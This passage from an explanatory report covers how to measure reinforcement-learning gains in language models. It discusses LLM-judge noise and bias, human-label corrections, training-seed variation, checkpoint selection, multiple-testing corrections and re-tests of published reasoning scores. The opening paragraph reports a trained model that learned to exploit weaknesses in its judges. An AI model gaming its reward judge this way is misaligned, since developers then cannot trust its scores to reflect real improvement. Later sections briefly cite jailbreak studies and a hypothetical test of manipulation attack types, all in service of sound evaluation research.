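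Models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring also got high scores from a separate judge. One of these models beat a stronger baseline in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons scored by GPT-4.1, which played no part in training. Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 of that model's replies and found that it had learned to exploit weaknesses in the judges. Good scores from a second judge are therefore useful evidence, but they can't rule out this kind of exploitation.

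In *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026), the researchers checked their results by scoring their models again with a judge from another developer, and their method still had the highest average. Under the new judge, a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 52.1 before training and 55.1 after.

Human raters offer a more independent check. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning without showing the raters which was which. By majority verdict, four language-model judges preferred the trained model in 63% of comparisons and the original in 13%, a lead of 50 points. The human majority preferred the trained model in 51% and the original in 9%, a lead of 42 points. Most of the disagreement was about ties. Excluding ties, the trained model won 83% of the time with the language models and 85% with people. The raters were not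 experts and the study was small, but it offers some evidence that the language models were right about the direction of the gain.

### Noise that more dialogues cannot remove

A judge's verdicts also depend on the judge model, the wording of its instructions and its temperature. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured these effects by varying the settings in combination. In a safety test, three judges scored 141 replies from four models, with five versions of the instructions and eight repeats.

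Messing estimated how much each source contributed to the variance of the average safety score. Differences in the judges' overall strictness contributed 44%. Disagreements between judges about particular replies added 17%, and differences in how judges reacted to the wording added 12%. Wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%, and temperature also contributed a negligible amount.

The usual standard error does not account for the choice of judge. In Messing's safety and political-ideology examples, it was 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected standard error.

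Messing ran a simulation using 4,676 human-rated comparisons of chatbots. He repeatedly drew samples scored by one judge with one set of instructions, and checked how often the usual 95% interval contained the average over all three judges and five sets of instructions. Coverage was reasonable with 100 comparisons but dropped to 78% with 2,000, because the interval kept narrowing around one judge's scores. Messing's corrected interval kept coverage at 95% or higher.

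That simulation uses the judges' average as the "true value", so the corrected interval covers disagreement between judges but not mistakes they share. Messing also notes that the method does not capture interactions between the tested model and the judge. These interactions are the most important kind of judge error in a before-and-after comparison.

### Why a comparison can be more reliable than a score

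In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured this interaction. Nine judges scored 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) from 0 to 5, with three repeats. The test items came from three public benchmarks and a set that Anand selected to separate good systems from bad ones.

Anand points out that pairing cancels a judge's strictness just as it cancels an item's difficulty, as long as the same judge scores both models. A comparison can therefore be reliable even when neither score is accurate. For the same reason, Messing's figures for a single average score should not be applied directly to the difference between two models.

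What remains is the extent to which a judge favours one system more than other judges do. This part does not shrink with more items. Suppose that, in the invented experiment, the gain reported by different judges varied around its average with a standard deviation of five points. If the judges erred independently and everything else stayed the same, the standard error of the gain would be:

| Dialogues | One judge | Three judges |
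|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8.3 points | 7.2 points |
| 600 | 5.4 points | 3.6 points |
| Unlimited | 5.0 points | 2.9 points |

In Anand's data, with one judge and 30 items, two systems had to differ by 0.58 to 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark, for the difference to be significant. Even with unlimited items, they would have had to differ by 0.40 to 1.09 points. The median improvement in 60 published results was 0.28 points on the same scale. This comparison is rough because many of those results came from benchmarks that Anand had not measured, and the panel of judges included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one. The judges agreed more closely when Anand kept only the six current models.

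Resampling only the items gave margins of error that were too small by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

#### Asking which reply is better

Anand also had four judges compare replies head to head. They disagreed far less about which systems were better than judges did with single scores, and one judge was enough for a reliable ranking. Even with only newer models included, reliability with unlimited items would have been at least 0.95, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.60 to 0.79 for single scores from the full panel. This part of the study had only 12 systems, but the gap is large.

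Head-to-head judging is also biased toward the reply shown first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first, and for one system the advantage was 25 points. Developers should therefore show the judge every pair in both orders.

### Remedies

#### Blinding and several judges

Developers should give the judge replies without model names or anything else that identifies the training run. This prevents bias based on labels, but a change in style can still affect the judge's decisions.

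Using several judges reduces the noise that comes from relying on one. Messing calculated that using three judges and three versions of the instructions would cut the standard error of the safety score by 49%, at nine times the cost. Judges from different developers are preferable because a panel from one model family is less independent than its size suggests. In Anand's tests of five open models, judges from different families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family.

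A panel of judges cannot correct a mistake that all its members make. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that, for some types of harmful request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

#### Human labels from both models

Developers can measure the judge's errors by having people label some of the replies from both models. Labels for only one model can't show whether the judge treats the other differently. The people should also work blind, as in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), where three researchers rated 150 replies without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. The judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.79 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect). But the replies came from 11 models, and about 14 replies per model is too few to tell whether the judge's errors differed between models.

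Detecting a difference in a judge's error rates between two models takes many labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false-pass rate from 0.1 to 0.2, developers would need about 200 genuinely bad replies from each model. If half of all replies are bad, people would have to label about 800 in total. A small check that finds no difference is weak evidence that the error rates are equal.

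Kaplan's test of a model against itself can't detect unequal errors either, because both sets of answers have the same style.

#### Correcting the estimate

Once the error rates are known, Lee and colleagues recover the true pass rate by rearranging the formula for the reported rate:

θ = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected interval must be wider for two reasons. Dividing by J magnifies the existing noise, and estimating the error rates from a limited number of labels adds more. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 test replies and 200 labelled ones, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Intervals from the raw scores almost never contained it, except at a few pass rates where the two kinds of error cancelled out.

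For the invented data, suppose people label 100 more replies from each model, half good and half bad, and find that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 for both models.

| Treatment of judge errors | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 15 points | 2 to 28 points |
| Known exactly and equal | 21 points | 3 to 40 points |
| Estimated separately for each model | 21 points | −2 to 45 points |

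Separate estimates for each model widen the interval enough to include zero. Pooling the labels would avoid most of that widening, but it assumes that the judge has the same error rates for both models. When Fiedler made that assumption in the biology example, the correction increased the error. For one judge, it moved Gemma from 13 points behind to 33 points behind.

Fiedler had better results with prediction-powered inference. This method starts from the pass rate among the human-labelled replies and uses the judge's scores only to adjust for differences between those replies and the rest. The resulting estimate had Gemma ahead by about 14 points, which is the right direction but far more than the true lead of 4.8 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

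Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference is biased if the share of good replies differs between the labelled set and the test set. Developers can avoid this bias by choosing test dialogues at random and labelling both models' replies to them. This removes the main argument for Lee's formula in a before-and-after comparison, where equal judge errors are a more doubtful assumption than equal shares of good replies.

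Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use a small set of trusted labels for each model to check whether a correction still works for that model. If a model fails the check, they do not report a score for it.

#### Testing one model against a limit

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, address the narrower question of whether one model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. They estimate the judge's error rates from a small human-labelled set, convert the limit into the failure rate the judge would report, and lower that threshold to allow for uncertainty.

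Suppose the limit is a 25% failure rate, and the judge passes 90% of acceptable replies (sensitivity) and flags 80% of failures (specificity). A model exactly at the limit would have a reported failure rate of 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 27.5%. With 10,000 judge-scored replies and 100 human labels, 25 of them failures, the formula lowers the threshold to 22.1%. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, the threshold would be 26.8%. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from having to estimate those rates the "oracle gap", and more human labels would narrow it.

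Passing this test would show that the trained model is acceptable, but not that training improved it. To compare two models, the developers would need error rates for each.

#### When human labels alone are better

In the same example, a model has an even chance of passing if its true failure rate is about 17.2%. With only the 100 human labels, that figure would be 17.9%, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts add nothing. Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which a judge does help, and accurate judges meet it.

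Lee and colleagues reach a similar result for estimating a pass rate. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before a corrected judge can give a better estimate than the same number of human labels, even with unlimited replies to score. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbots was accurate enough, although one was on an easier benchmark.

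People could label all 120 replies from the 60 invented dialogues, which would be less work than the 200 extra labels in the correction example. The developers would then not need to estimate the judge's errors.

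## Training seeds, checkpoint choice and many metrics

The 60 invented dialogues test only one trained model, even if people score every reply correctly. The training seed usually sets the order of the training prompts and the replies that the model samples while it learns. In reinforcement learning the model learns from those replies, so a small early difference between two runs can grow. A claim about the training method therefore needs more training runs, because more test dialogues can't show how another run would turn out.

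### Five training runs

Suppose the developers repeat the training four times with new seeds. The untrained model and all five trained models then answer the same 60 dialogues five times each. The original run gains 15 points, and the four new runs gain 4, 9, −2 and 11. The mean gain is 7.4 points, about half the original gain.

The five gains have a standard deviation of 6.6 points, so the standard error of their mean is 6.6/√5, or 2.9 points. With four degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.78, which gives a 95% interval from about −1 to 16 points and a p-value of 0.07. The first run alone had an interval of 2 to 28 points and looked significant. The two intervals are compatible because the single-run interval covers variation across new dialogues for one trained model, while the five-run interval covers variation across new training runs on these dialogues.

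Two or three runs are too few to give a narrow interval. The first two gains alone would give an interval from −60 to 79 points, because the multiplier for one degree of freedom is 12.7. The first three would give an interval from −4 to 23 points.

*What Broke & Why* gives a formula for the number of runs needed to compare two training methods with 80% power:

runs per method = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² / Δ²

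Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference. With a σ of 5 points, as the book's experiments suggested, detecting a difference of five points takes 16 runs per method, three points takes 44 and two points takes about 99. A comparison with one fixed untrained model needs roughly half as many, because only the trained model varies between runs. If the invented method's true gain were 7.4 points and its σ were 6.6, about nine runs would give 80% power on these dialogues.

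### Analysing runs and dialogues together

The interval from −1 to 16 treats the 60 dialogues as fixed. If they happened to suit this kind of training, all five gains would be too high together, and the spread between runs would not show it. Runs and dialogues are "crossed" sources of variation, meaning that every run is paired with every dialogue. The variance of the average gain has three parts:

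variance = σ²_run / R + σ²_dialogue / N + σ²_rest / (R × N)

R is the number of runs and N is the number of dialogues. The first term reflects how much the true gain varies between runs. The second reflects how much the gain, averaged over runs, varies between dialogues. The third covers the remaining variation, including prediction noise and dialogues that only some runs handle better. An analyst can estimate all three by fitting a mixed-effects model to the 300 paired differences.

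Suppose the estimates are 0.00333, 0.10 and 0.06. The standard error of the average gain would then be:

| Dialogues | One run | Five runs | Twenty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7.7 points | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |
| 600 | 6.0 points | 2.9 points | 1.8 points |
| Unlimited | 5.8 points | 2.6 points | 1.3 points |

With one run, the standard error cannot fall below 5.8 points, however many dialogues are used. With five runs and 60 dialogues, the dialogues contribute more uncertainty than the runs, and the interval for the method on new dialogues widens to about −3 to 18 points.

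Sellam and colleagues' resampling method, the Multi-Bootstrap, serves the same purpose without a formula. It draws runs and dialogues separately, then averages the gain over every pairing of a drawn run with a drawn dialogue. As before, dialogues that share a scenario should be drawn together.

In their own example, leaving out either source of variation lowered the p-value. They compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, with 25 models for each and a test covering 60 occupations. The p-value was 0.132 when they resampled both models and occupations, 0.005 when they resampled only the models, and 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations.

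With few runs, this bootstrap tends to produce intervals that are too narrow. Resampling only the five invented gains gives an interval from about 2 to 12 points, which excludes zero, while the t interval includes it.

### How much reinforcement learning runs vary

Researchers met this problem before they applied reinforcement learning to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot ten times with identical settings and different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), although both came from the same method. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran each of five game-playing algorithms 100 times. They found that published scores, typically from 3 to 20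 runs, could be far from the score that many more runs would give, and that bootstrap intervals from three runs were too narrow.

For small language models, recent evidence ranges from almost no variation between seeds to complete failure. Most of it concerns GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026), in *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, trained a three-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles with four seeds and obtained accuracies of 43.2%, 47.0%, 7.7% and 7.7%. No run scored near the mean of 26.4%, so listing all four results is more useful than reporting an average with an error bar. GRPO learns little from a prompt when every sampled answer fails, which may help explain why a run that starts badly can stay bad.

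Pant and colleagues' method beat a fixed training schedule on all four seeds, but they decline to claim significance. A sign test supports their caution, since four wins out of four give a two-sided p-value of 0.125.

The spread between seeds depends on the model and the test. Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) ran two seeds per setting in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*. On one mathematics test with 2,400 questions, two runs of a four-billion-parameter model were nearly eight points apart, while two runs of a seven-billion-parameter model in another setting were about a tenth of a point apart. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation between seeds was 0.7 to 1.0 points for seven-billion-parameter models and at most about 0.5 for 32-billion-parameter models.

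A few runs are enough when their results agree closely. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares a new method with GRPO on three paired seeds, averaging over six mathematics tests and 32 answers per question. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the new method gained 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points over GRPO, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 2.6 points for the average gain on those tests. The figure of 99 runs for a two-point gain therefore applies only where runs vary as much as they did in *What Broke & Why*.

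A few runs give a poor estimate of the spread between runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three runs had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but the 95% interval for the true standard deviation was 2.3 to 27.7 points. For the five invented runs, the interval is about 4 to 19 points.

#### Separating training variation from test noise

Scores from different runs also differ because of prediction noise. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports two identical safety-training runs whose refusal rates differed by 20 points, which was only two replies on a ten-prompt test. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three near-identical runs of an eight-billion-parameter model differed by about two points, and the researchers attribute most of the variation on individual tests to sampling noise in the evaluation. "Several seeds" can also mean evaluation seeds, as in *A Sober Look at Progress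 in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), where Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues repeatedly tested finished models on small mathematics tests.

Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. More pairs differed significantly than chance would predict on NQ, a question-answering test, and fewer did on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage. A paired test treats questions as independent, but one training seed can affect the answers to many questions at once. On HellaSwag, the models' scores were closer together than they would have been if each answer had changed independently. The error bar from a single run can therefore overstate or understate the variation between runs.

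One of two models trained with the same method but different seeds may really be better, so a significant difference between them isn't necessarily a false positive. But that difference can't be evidence for a better method.

#### Evidence on safety behaviour

Most of these studies measure mathematics or coding, and the closest evidence on safety comes from other kinds of training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on harmless instructions with five seeds per setting. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter model complied with 73% or 82% of unsafe requests depending on the seed, although random variation in its replies contributed to that gap. Fine-tuning raised compliance in every setting, so the direction of the effect was more stable than its size.

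In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 75 one-billion-parameter models the same safety training twice, with a different seed each time. The safety-training seed accounted for 19% of the variance in how often models failed to refuse, but it hardly changed which jailbreaks worked. Failure rates across prompts correlated at 0.984 between two copies of the same starting model, and at 0.811 when the starting models shared training data but came from different pretraining runs.

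Repeating the reinforcement learning from one untrained model supports a claim only about that starting point. For example, the three GRPO runs in *WinDOM* (2026) differed by less than a point, but all began from the same checkpoint. To claim that a method works on other models, developers need several untrained models as well as several seeds.

### What one run can support

With one run, the developers can say that this trained model did better than this untrained model, and give the interval for new dialogues. They can also calculate how much variation between runs would undermine a broader claim about the training method. The original 15-point gain has a standard error of 6.65 points, so a standard deviation between runs of 3.8 points would bring zero into the interval for the method. With a standard deviation of 5 points, that interval would run from about −1 to 31.

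These calculations borrow a standard deviation from elsewhere, so they test how fragile the conclusion is but can't replace more runs. *What Broke & Why* accepts single-seed results for quantities such as processing speed, where repeated measurements can limit the error, but not for small gains from training. Its author withdrew an earlier claim that 4-bit training matched the quality of a higher-precision version, because it rested on one seed.

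### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers usually save several versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one with the best score. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will be about 1.54 standard errors too high on average. With 60 dialogues and a true pass rate of 65%, that is 9.5 percentage points. Checkpoints tested on the same dialogues share some of their errors, which would reduce the excess to 6.7 points if the correlation between errors were 0.5.

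*What Broke & Why* reports that one checkpoint of a search agent scored 66.7% and 41.7% on two tests with about 36 questions each. With 500 questions per test, the same checkpoint scored 55.6% and 35.0%.

The choice of checkpoint can also reverse a comparison between methods. Agarwal and colleagues found that one algorithm had appeared better than another partly because its developers reported its highest score during training. The ranking reversed when both algorithms were scored at the end of training.

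Developers can avoid selection bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of dialogues and testing it once on another that shares no scenarios with the first. A small selection set may lead to a worse choice, but it doesn't bias the final estimate. Developers can also avoid the choice altogether by fixing the checkpoint in advance. *MLToolBench* (2026), which trained a 35-billion-parameter model with three seeds, reports results from the final checkpoint of every run.

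Choosing the best seed causes the same bias. The best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, or 7.7 points in the invented example, so a true gain of 7.4 would typically appear as about 15. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several codebases included tools to search for the best seed. A favourable seed can also end up as the main result by accident. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), a new method beat GRPO by 1.0 point on first attempts in the main experiment, but lost by 0.1 and 0.5 points with two other seeds. When allowed 256 attempts, it beat GRPO with all three seeds.

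Selecting dialogues can also create a false gain. Suppose the developers keep only the dialogues that the untrained model failed and reuse those failures as its test results. Its pass rate is then 0%, and even an unchanged model would seem to improve when it answered again. Both models therefore need to answer the dialogues again after the selection. Chang and colleagues took this precaution when they looked for the prompts that worked best against a model. They used half of its replies to choose the prompts and the other half to score it.

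### Several attack types or metrics

A developer who tests six independent outcomes at the 0.05 level has a 26% chance of at least one false positive if training changed nothing. Two standard corrections limit this problem in different ways. Suppose a larger test, with 60 dialogues for each of six attack types, gives these p-values:

| Attack type | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
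|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| False authority | 0.018 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| Repeated insistence | 0.022 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| Made-up emergency | 0.041 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| Role play | 0.20 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| Threats | 0.60 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Holm's procedure compares the smallest of the six p-values with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. The p-value for flattery is below 0.05/6, but the one for false authority is above 0.05/5, so only flattery is significant. The procedure keeps the chance of one or more false positives at or below 5%, however the tests are related.

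The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure compares the k-th smallest p-value with k × 0.05/6 and finds the largest k for which the p-value is at or below this threshold. Here k is 3, so the results with the three smallest p-values are significant. False authority is significant even though it misses its own threshold, because a larger p-value meets its threshold. The procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5% when the tests are independent, and also for many positively related tests.

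Holm's procedure suits a developer who will announce each significant result as a separate finding, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for attack types to test further, where a few false positives do little harm.

Neither helps much if each group has only a few dialogues. If the original 60 dialogues covered six attack types with ten dialogues each, an exact McNemar test on one type would need at least eight discordant pairs out of ten, all favouring the trained model, to meet Holm's first threshold.

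#### Naming one outcome in advance

When one decision depends on the test, it is usually better to choose a primary outcome before seeing any results, such as the overall pass rate at the final checkpoint. That outcome then needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Detecting a 15-point gain with 80% power takes about 93 dialogues at the 0.05 level, but about 143 at Holm's first threshold. Developers can still report the other outcomes as secondary results, with intervals and the number of outcomes they examined.

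The metric has to be chosen before the comparison because different metrics can favour different models. *What Broke & Why* describes a comparison of four training methods in which the method with the highest validation accuracy at step 40 ranked last on training reward over 100 steps. The book recommends fixing the metric and the training budget in advance, and preferring a score on unseen test items to the training reward.

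If the developers will release the model only when it improves on one primary outcome, resisting manipulation, and stays within a set margin on another, helpfulness, they can test each at the full 0.05 level, because a false positive on one alone would not lead to release. Correcting for multiple tests makes harmful side effects easier to miss, so the developers should report the uncorrected interval for each side effect and judge whether the worst plausible value is acceptable.

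## How reinforcement learning gains are reported, and what re-evaluation found

Papers usually report a reinforcement learning gain as a before-and-after table, a training curve or a relative percentage. Since 2025, several groups have re-tested published models and found that many gains shrank, although some held up. Most of this work is on mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but papers on dialogue have the same weaknesses.

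### What the usual report leaves out

A before-and-after table gives two averages per test, so readers can't tell how many items changed in each direction. The number after a "±" may be a standard deviation across repeated runs, a standard error or half the width of a 95% interval. With ten runs, the standard deviation is about three times the standard error of their average.

If every checkpoint on a training curve is tested on the same 60 dialogues, the curve does not show how much the scores would vary with a different set of dialogues. This is true however many checkpoints it plots and however smooth it looks.

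Other curves plot the training reward, whose meaning can change during training. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* introduces AT-GRPO, which trains a chatbot against a simulated user who can end the conversation. The chatbot earns more reward when the simulated user is less likely to leave, and the researchers make that user stricter every ten steps. A reply that earns 0.5 at the start would earn only 0.4 at step 100, so the reward curve could fall while the chatbot improved.

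Relative gains are hard to interpret without the starting rate, since "doubled" can mean a rise from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 80%.

### Re-testing small reasoning models

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on three mathematics tests, using 20 evaluation seeds for each. Two of the tests, AIME'24 and AMC'23, have only 30 and 40 questions, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 and 2.5 percentage points, respectively.

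The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The 15-point figure is probably the full range of scores rather than a standard deviation. If a model answers 30 questions independently, the standard deviation of its score can't exceed 9.1 points, and the largest in the paper's main results table is 9.0. Even with a standard deviation of 5 points, a single run is weak evidence of a small gain.

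Changing the temperature also moved scores by up to 15 points. Running one 1.5-billion-parameter model on five computer clusters gave AIME'24 scores up to 8 points apart. Chance would explain part of that gap. If scores varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest and lowest of five ten-seed averages would typically differ by nearly 4 points.

#### Which gains survived

The researchers then re-tested published models under one standard procedure, with ten seeds on the short tests and three on the longer ones. Several of these models started from R1-Distill-1.5B, which was trained to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. Further reinforcement learning produced the other three models in this table.

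| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (before) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in these models, but DeepScaleR improved on all six of their tests.

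The "±" values are standard deviations across seeds, so they describe how much single runs vary. A reader could mistakenly dismiss the gain on AIME'24 because the ranges for R1-Distill and DeepScaleR overlap. One of the paper's figures encourages this mistake by showing the new methods' scores inside the spread of the original model's runs and describing them as not significantly better.

The averages are much more precise than single runs. Dividing each standard deviation by √10 gives standard errors of 1.5 points for R1-Distill and 2.1 for DeepScaleR. The 8.3-point difference between them has a standard error of 2.6 points and a 95% interval of about 3 to 14 points. For Open-RS3, the interval is about −3 to 5 points, which excludes the published gains but is consistent with a small one.

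Both intervals apply only to these 30 questions. Calculating a paired standard error for new questions requires the results for each question, which the averages don't contain. If the true gap between R1-Distill and DeepScaleR varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 25 points, the interval for new questions would run from about −2 to 19 points. DeepScaleR's similar gain on AIME'25, a separate set of questions, is therefore valuable additional evidence.

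Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret smaller gains on AIME'25 as a sign that some methods had overfitted to older tests. The evidence is weak for FastCuRL, whose gain fell from 7.6 to 4.7 points, because the standard error of that change is 2.9 points even before allowing for data noise. It is stronger for LIMR, a seven-billion-parameter model that gained 10 points on AIME'24 and lost 0.9 on AIME'25.

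#### Larger gains from base models

Gains were much larger when reinforcement learning started from a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not tuned to follow instructions. The table compares the best reinforcement learning result on MATH500, a 500-question test, with the result from Qwen's own tuned version. Qwen developed the base models.

| Base model | Before | After reinforcement learning | Qwen's instruction-tuned version |
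|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.3 | 12.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 51.7 | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3 | 79.4 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6 | 83.9 | 77.1 |

Noise can't explain these gains. Even without pairing, the 15-point rise for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is more than five standard errors. In three of the four rows, however, Qwen's instruction tuning did better. The exception is Open Reasoner Zero, trained from Qwen2.5-7B. Hochlehnert and colleagues write that it beat the instruction-tuned model on every test, but their table shows that it scored lower on Minerva, 31.6 against 34.9.

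The "before" score in the first row may also understate the model's mathematical ability. The score rose from 3.3% to 57.5% after instruction tuning. Before tuning, the model may have failed to stop generating text, or put its answer where the scoring program couldn't find it.

### When the untrained model scores too low

A reported gain can be too large because the trained model's score is too high or because the untrained model's score is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked for the second problem in a 2025 online post about seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with scores from the model's developer or from the standardised tests above. Most of the papers reported a starting score well below these other scores, and in several cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in the other measurements.

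One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, had attracted attention because Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even when trained with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correct answers. The paper reported that the untrained model scored 49% on MATH500, but Hochlehnert's team measured 64.3%. The last column below shows how much of each gain would remain if the untrained score were 64.3% and the trained scores stayed the same.

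| Reward used in training | Reported gain | Gain from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 points | 13.5 points |
| Majority vote of the model's own answers | 26.5 points | 11.2 points |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 points | 9.3 points |
| Correct answer to a single example | 24.4 points | 9.1 points |
| Random | 21.4 points | 6.1 points |
| Correct format only | 16.4 points | 1.1 points |

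Every gain shrinks by the same 15.3 points, so the random reward's gain would fall from 74% to 45% of the gain from correct answers.

#### The dispute over 49% and 64.3%

A critic challenged the higher starting score. Qwen reported 55.4% for the same model even with four worked examples in the prompt, so 49% without them seemed believable. The critic also pointed out that a better testing procedure might raise scores by about 15 points both before and after training, which would leave the gains unchanged. Someone would have to test both versions with the same procedure to find out.

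The post's authors replied that the 55.4% came from the full MATH test, while the disputed scores were for the 500-question subset. They cited measurements of about 64% on the subset from two other papers. They had not re-tested the trained models because, as far as they knew, the models had not been released.

The difference between the tests probably explains only part of the gap. A random subset of 500 questions would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a nine-point gap from the full test would be very unlikely by chance. Three separate measurements near 64% are better evidence for the higher baseline, but they don't show how the trained models would have scored under the same procedure. The critic eventually concluded that the papers gave too little evidence for confidence in their claims, which is weaker than concluding that the claims were false.

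Chandak and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the trained models answered without worked examples, while Qwen's official scores for untrained models used them. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt, which require no training. That is a reasonable standard for a claim about reasoning, but learning the format is still a real, if modest, improvement for a developer who wants a model that works without examples.

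### Matching prompts and budgets

The same problem can arise in dialogue. Suppose a limit on reply length cut off six of the untrained model's 60 invented answers, and the judge failed all six. If four of them would have passed if complete, the untrained model's total would rise from 30 to 34, and the 15-point gain would fall to 8.3 points. Reinforcement learning often changes the length of replies, so the same limit can affect the two versions differently.

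Giving both models identical settings doesn't always solve this. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models did worse without their usual chat template (the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's), while some base models may do better without one. They recommend tuning temperature and similar settings separately for each model. This makes the comparison fairer, but picking the best of many settings inflates a score just as picking the best checkpoint does, so the settings should be chosen on a separate set of dialogues. A developer could then report two comparisons, one with identical settings and one with each model's best settings.

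The budget includes the number of attempts. A model that solves each question 30% of the time will solve 83% of them at least once in five independent attempts. If a paper gave the trained model five attempts and the untrained model one, their scores would differ by 53 points even if training had changed nothing. In adversarial dialogue, the attacker should get the same number of turns and retries against both versions.

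#### Reported and reproduced scores

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that reported reasoning gains should be treated as provisional because of unequal budgets, a fall in abstentions and leaked test questions. They re-tested trained models with matched settings and averaged the results over three seeds.

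| Model and test | Reported | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3, AIME'24 | 46.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3, AIME'24 | 39.3 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR, AIME'24 | 43.1 | 38.5 |
| Polaris-7B, AIME'24 | 72.6 | 66.5 |
| Polaris-7B, AMC'23 | 89.0 | 93.6 |
| DAPO-32B, AIME'24 | 50.0 | 51.6 |

Two of the six scores rose. Differences of a few points could easily be noise with three seeds on 30 questions, but the 16-point gap for Open-RS3 is too large to be noise. The gap is also consistent with the score of 29.7 that Hochlehnert's team measured.

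Averaging the scores of 64 answers estimates the same quantity as scoring a single attempt, but with less noise. The expected score would rise only if a question counted as solved when any of the 64 answers was right. An early version of the paper included the incorrect claim that averaging inflates the score. A revised version softens this claim and presents the gaps as evidence that scores are sensitive to how researchers measure them.

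#### Fewer abstentions

A model can raise its accuracy by attempting questions it used to decline. Suppose an untrained model answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 240 right. After training, it answers all 1,000 and gets 240 of the original 600 and 40 of the other 400 right. Its accuracy rises from 24% to 28%, while its wrong answers double from 360 to 720.

Tu and colleagues found a large fall in abstentions on factual questions, but their results don't tie it specifically to reinforcement learning. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model left 1,136 questions unanswered. A version trained on worked solutions left 102, and one trained with reinforcement learning left 103. The pattern was similar at 32 billion parameters. At both sizes, accuracy stayed flat or fell slightly on the questions that all models of that size attempted. Abstentions also fell in the much larger DeepSeek models, from 480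 to 81, but their accuracy on shared questions rose from 27.5% to 34.6%.

#### Leaked questions

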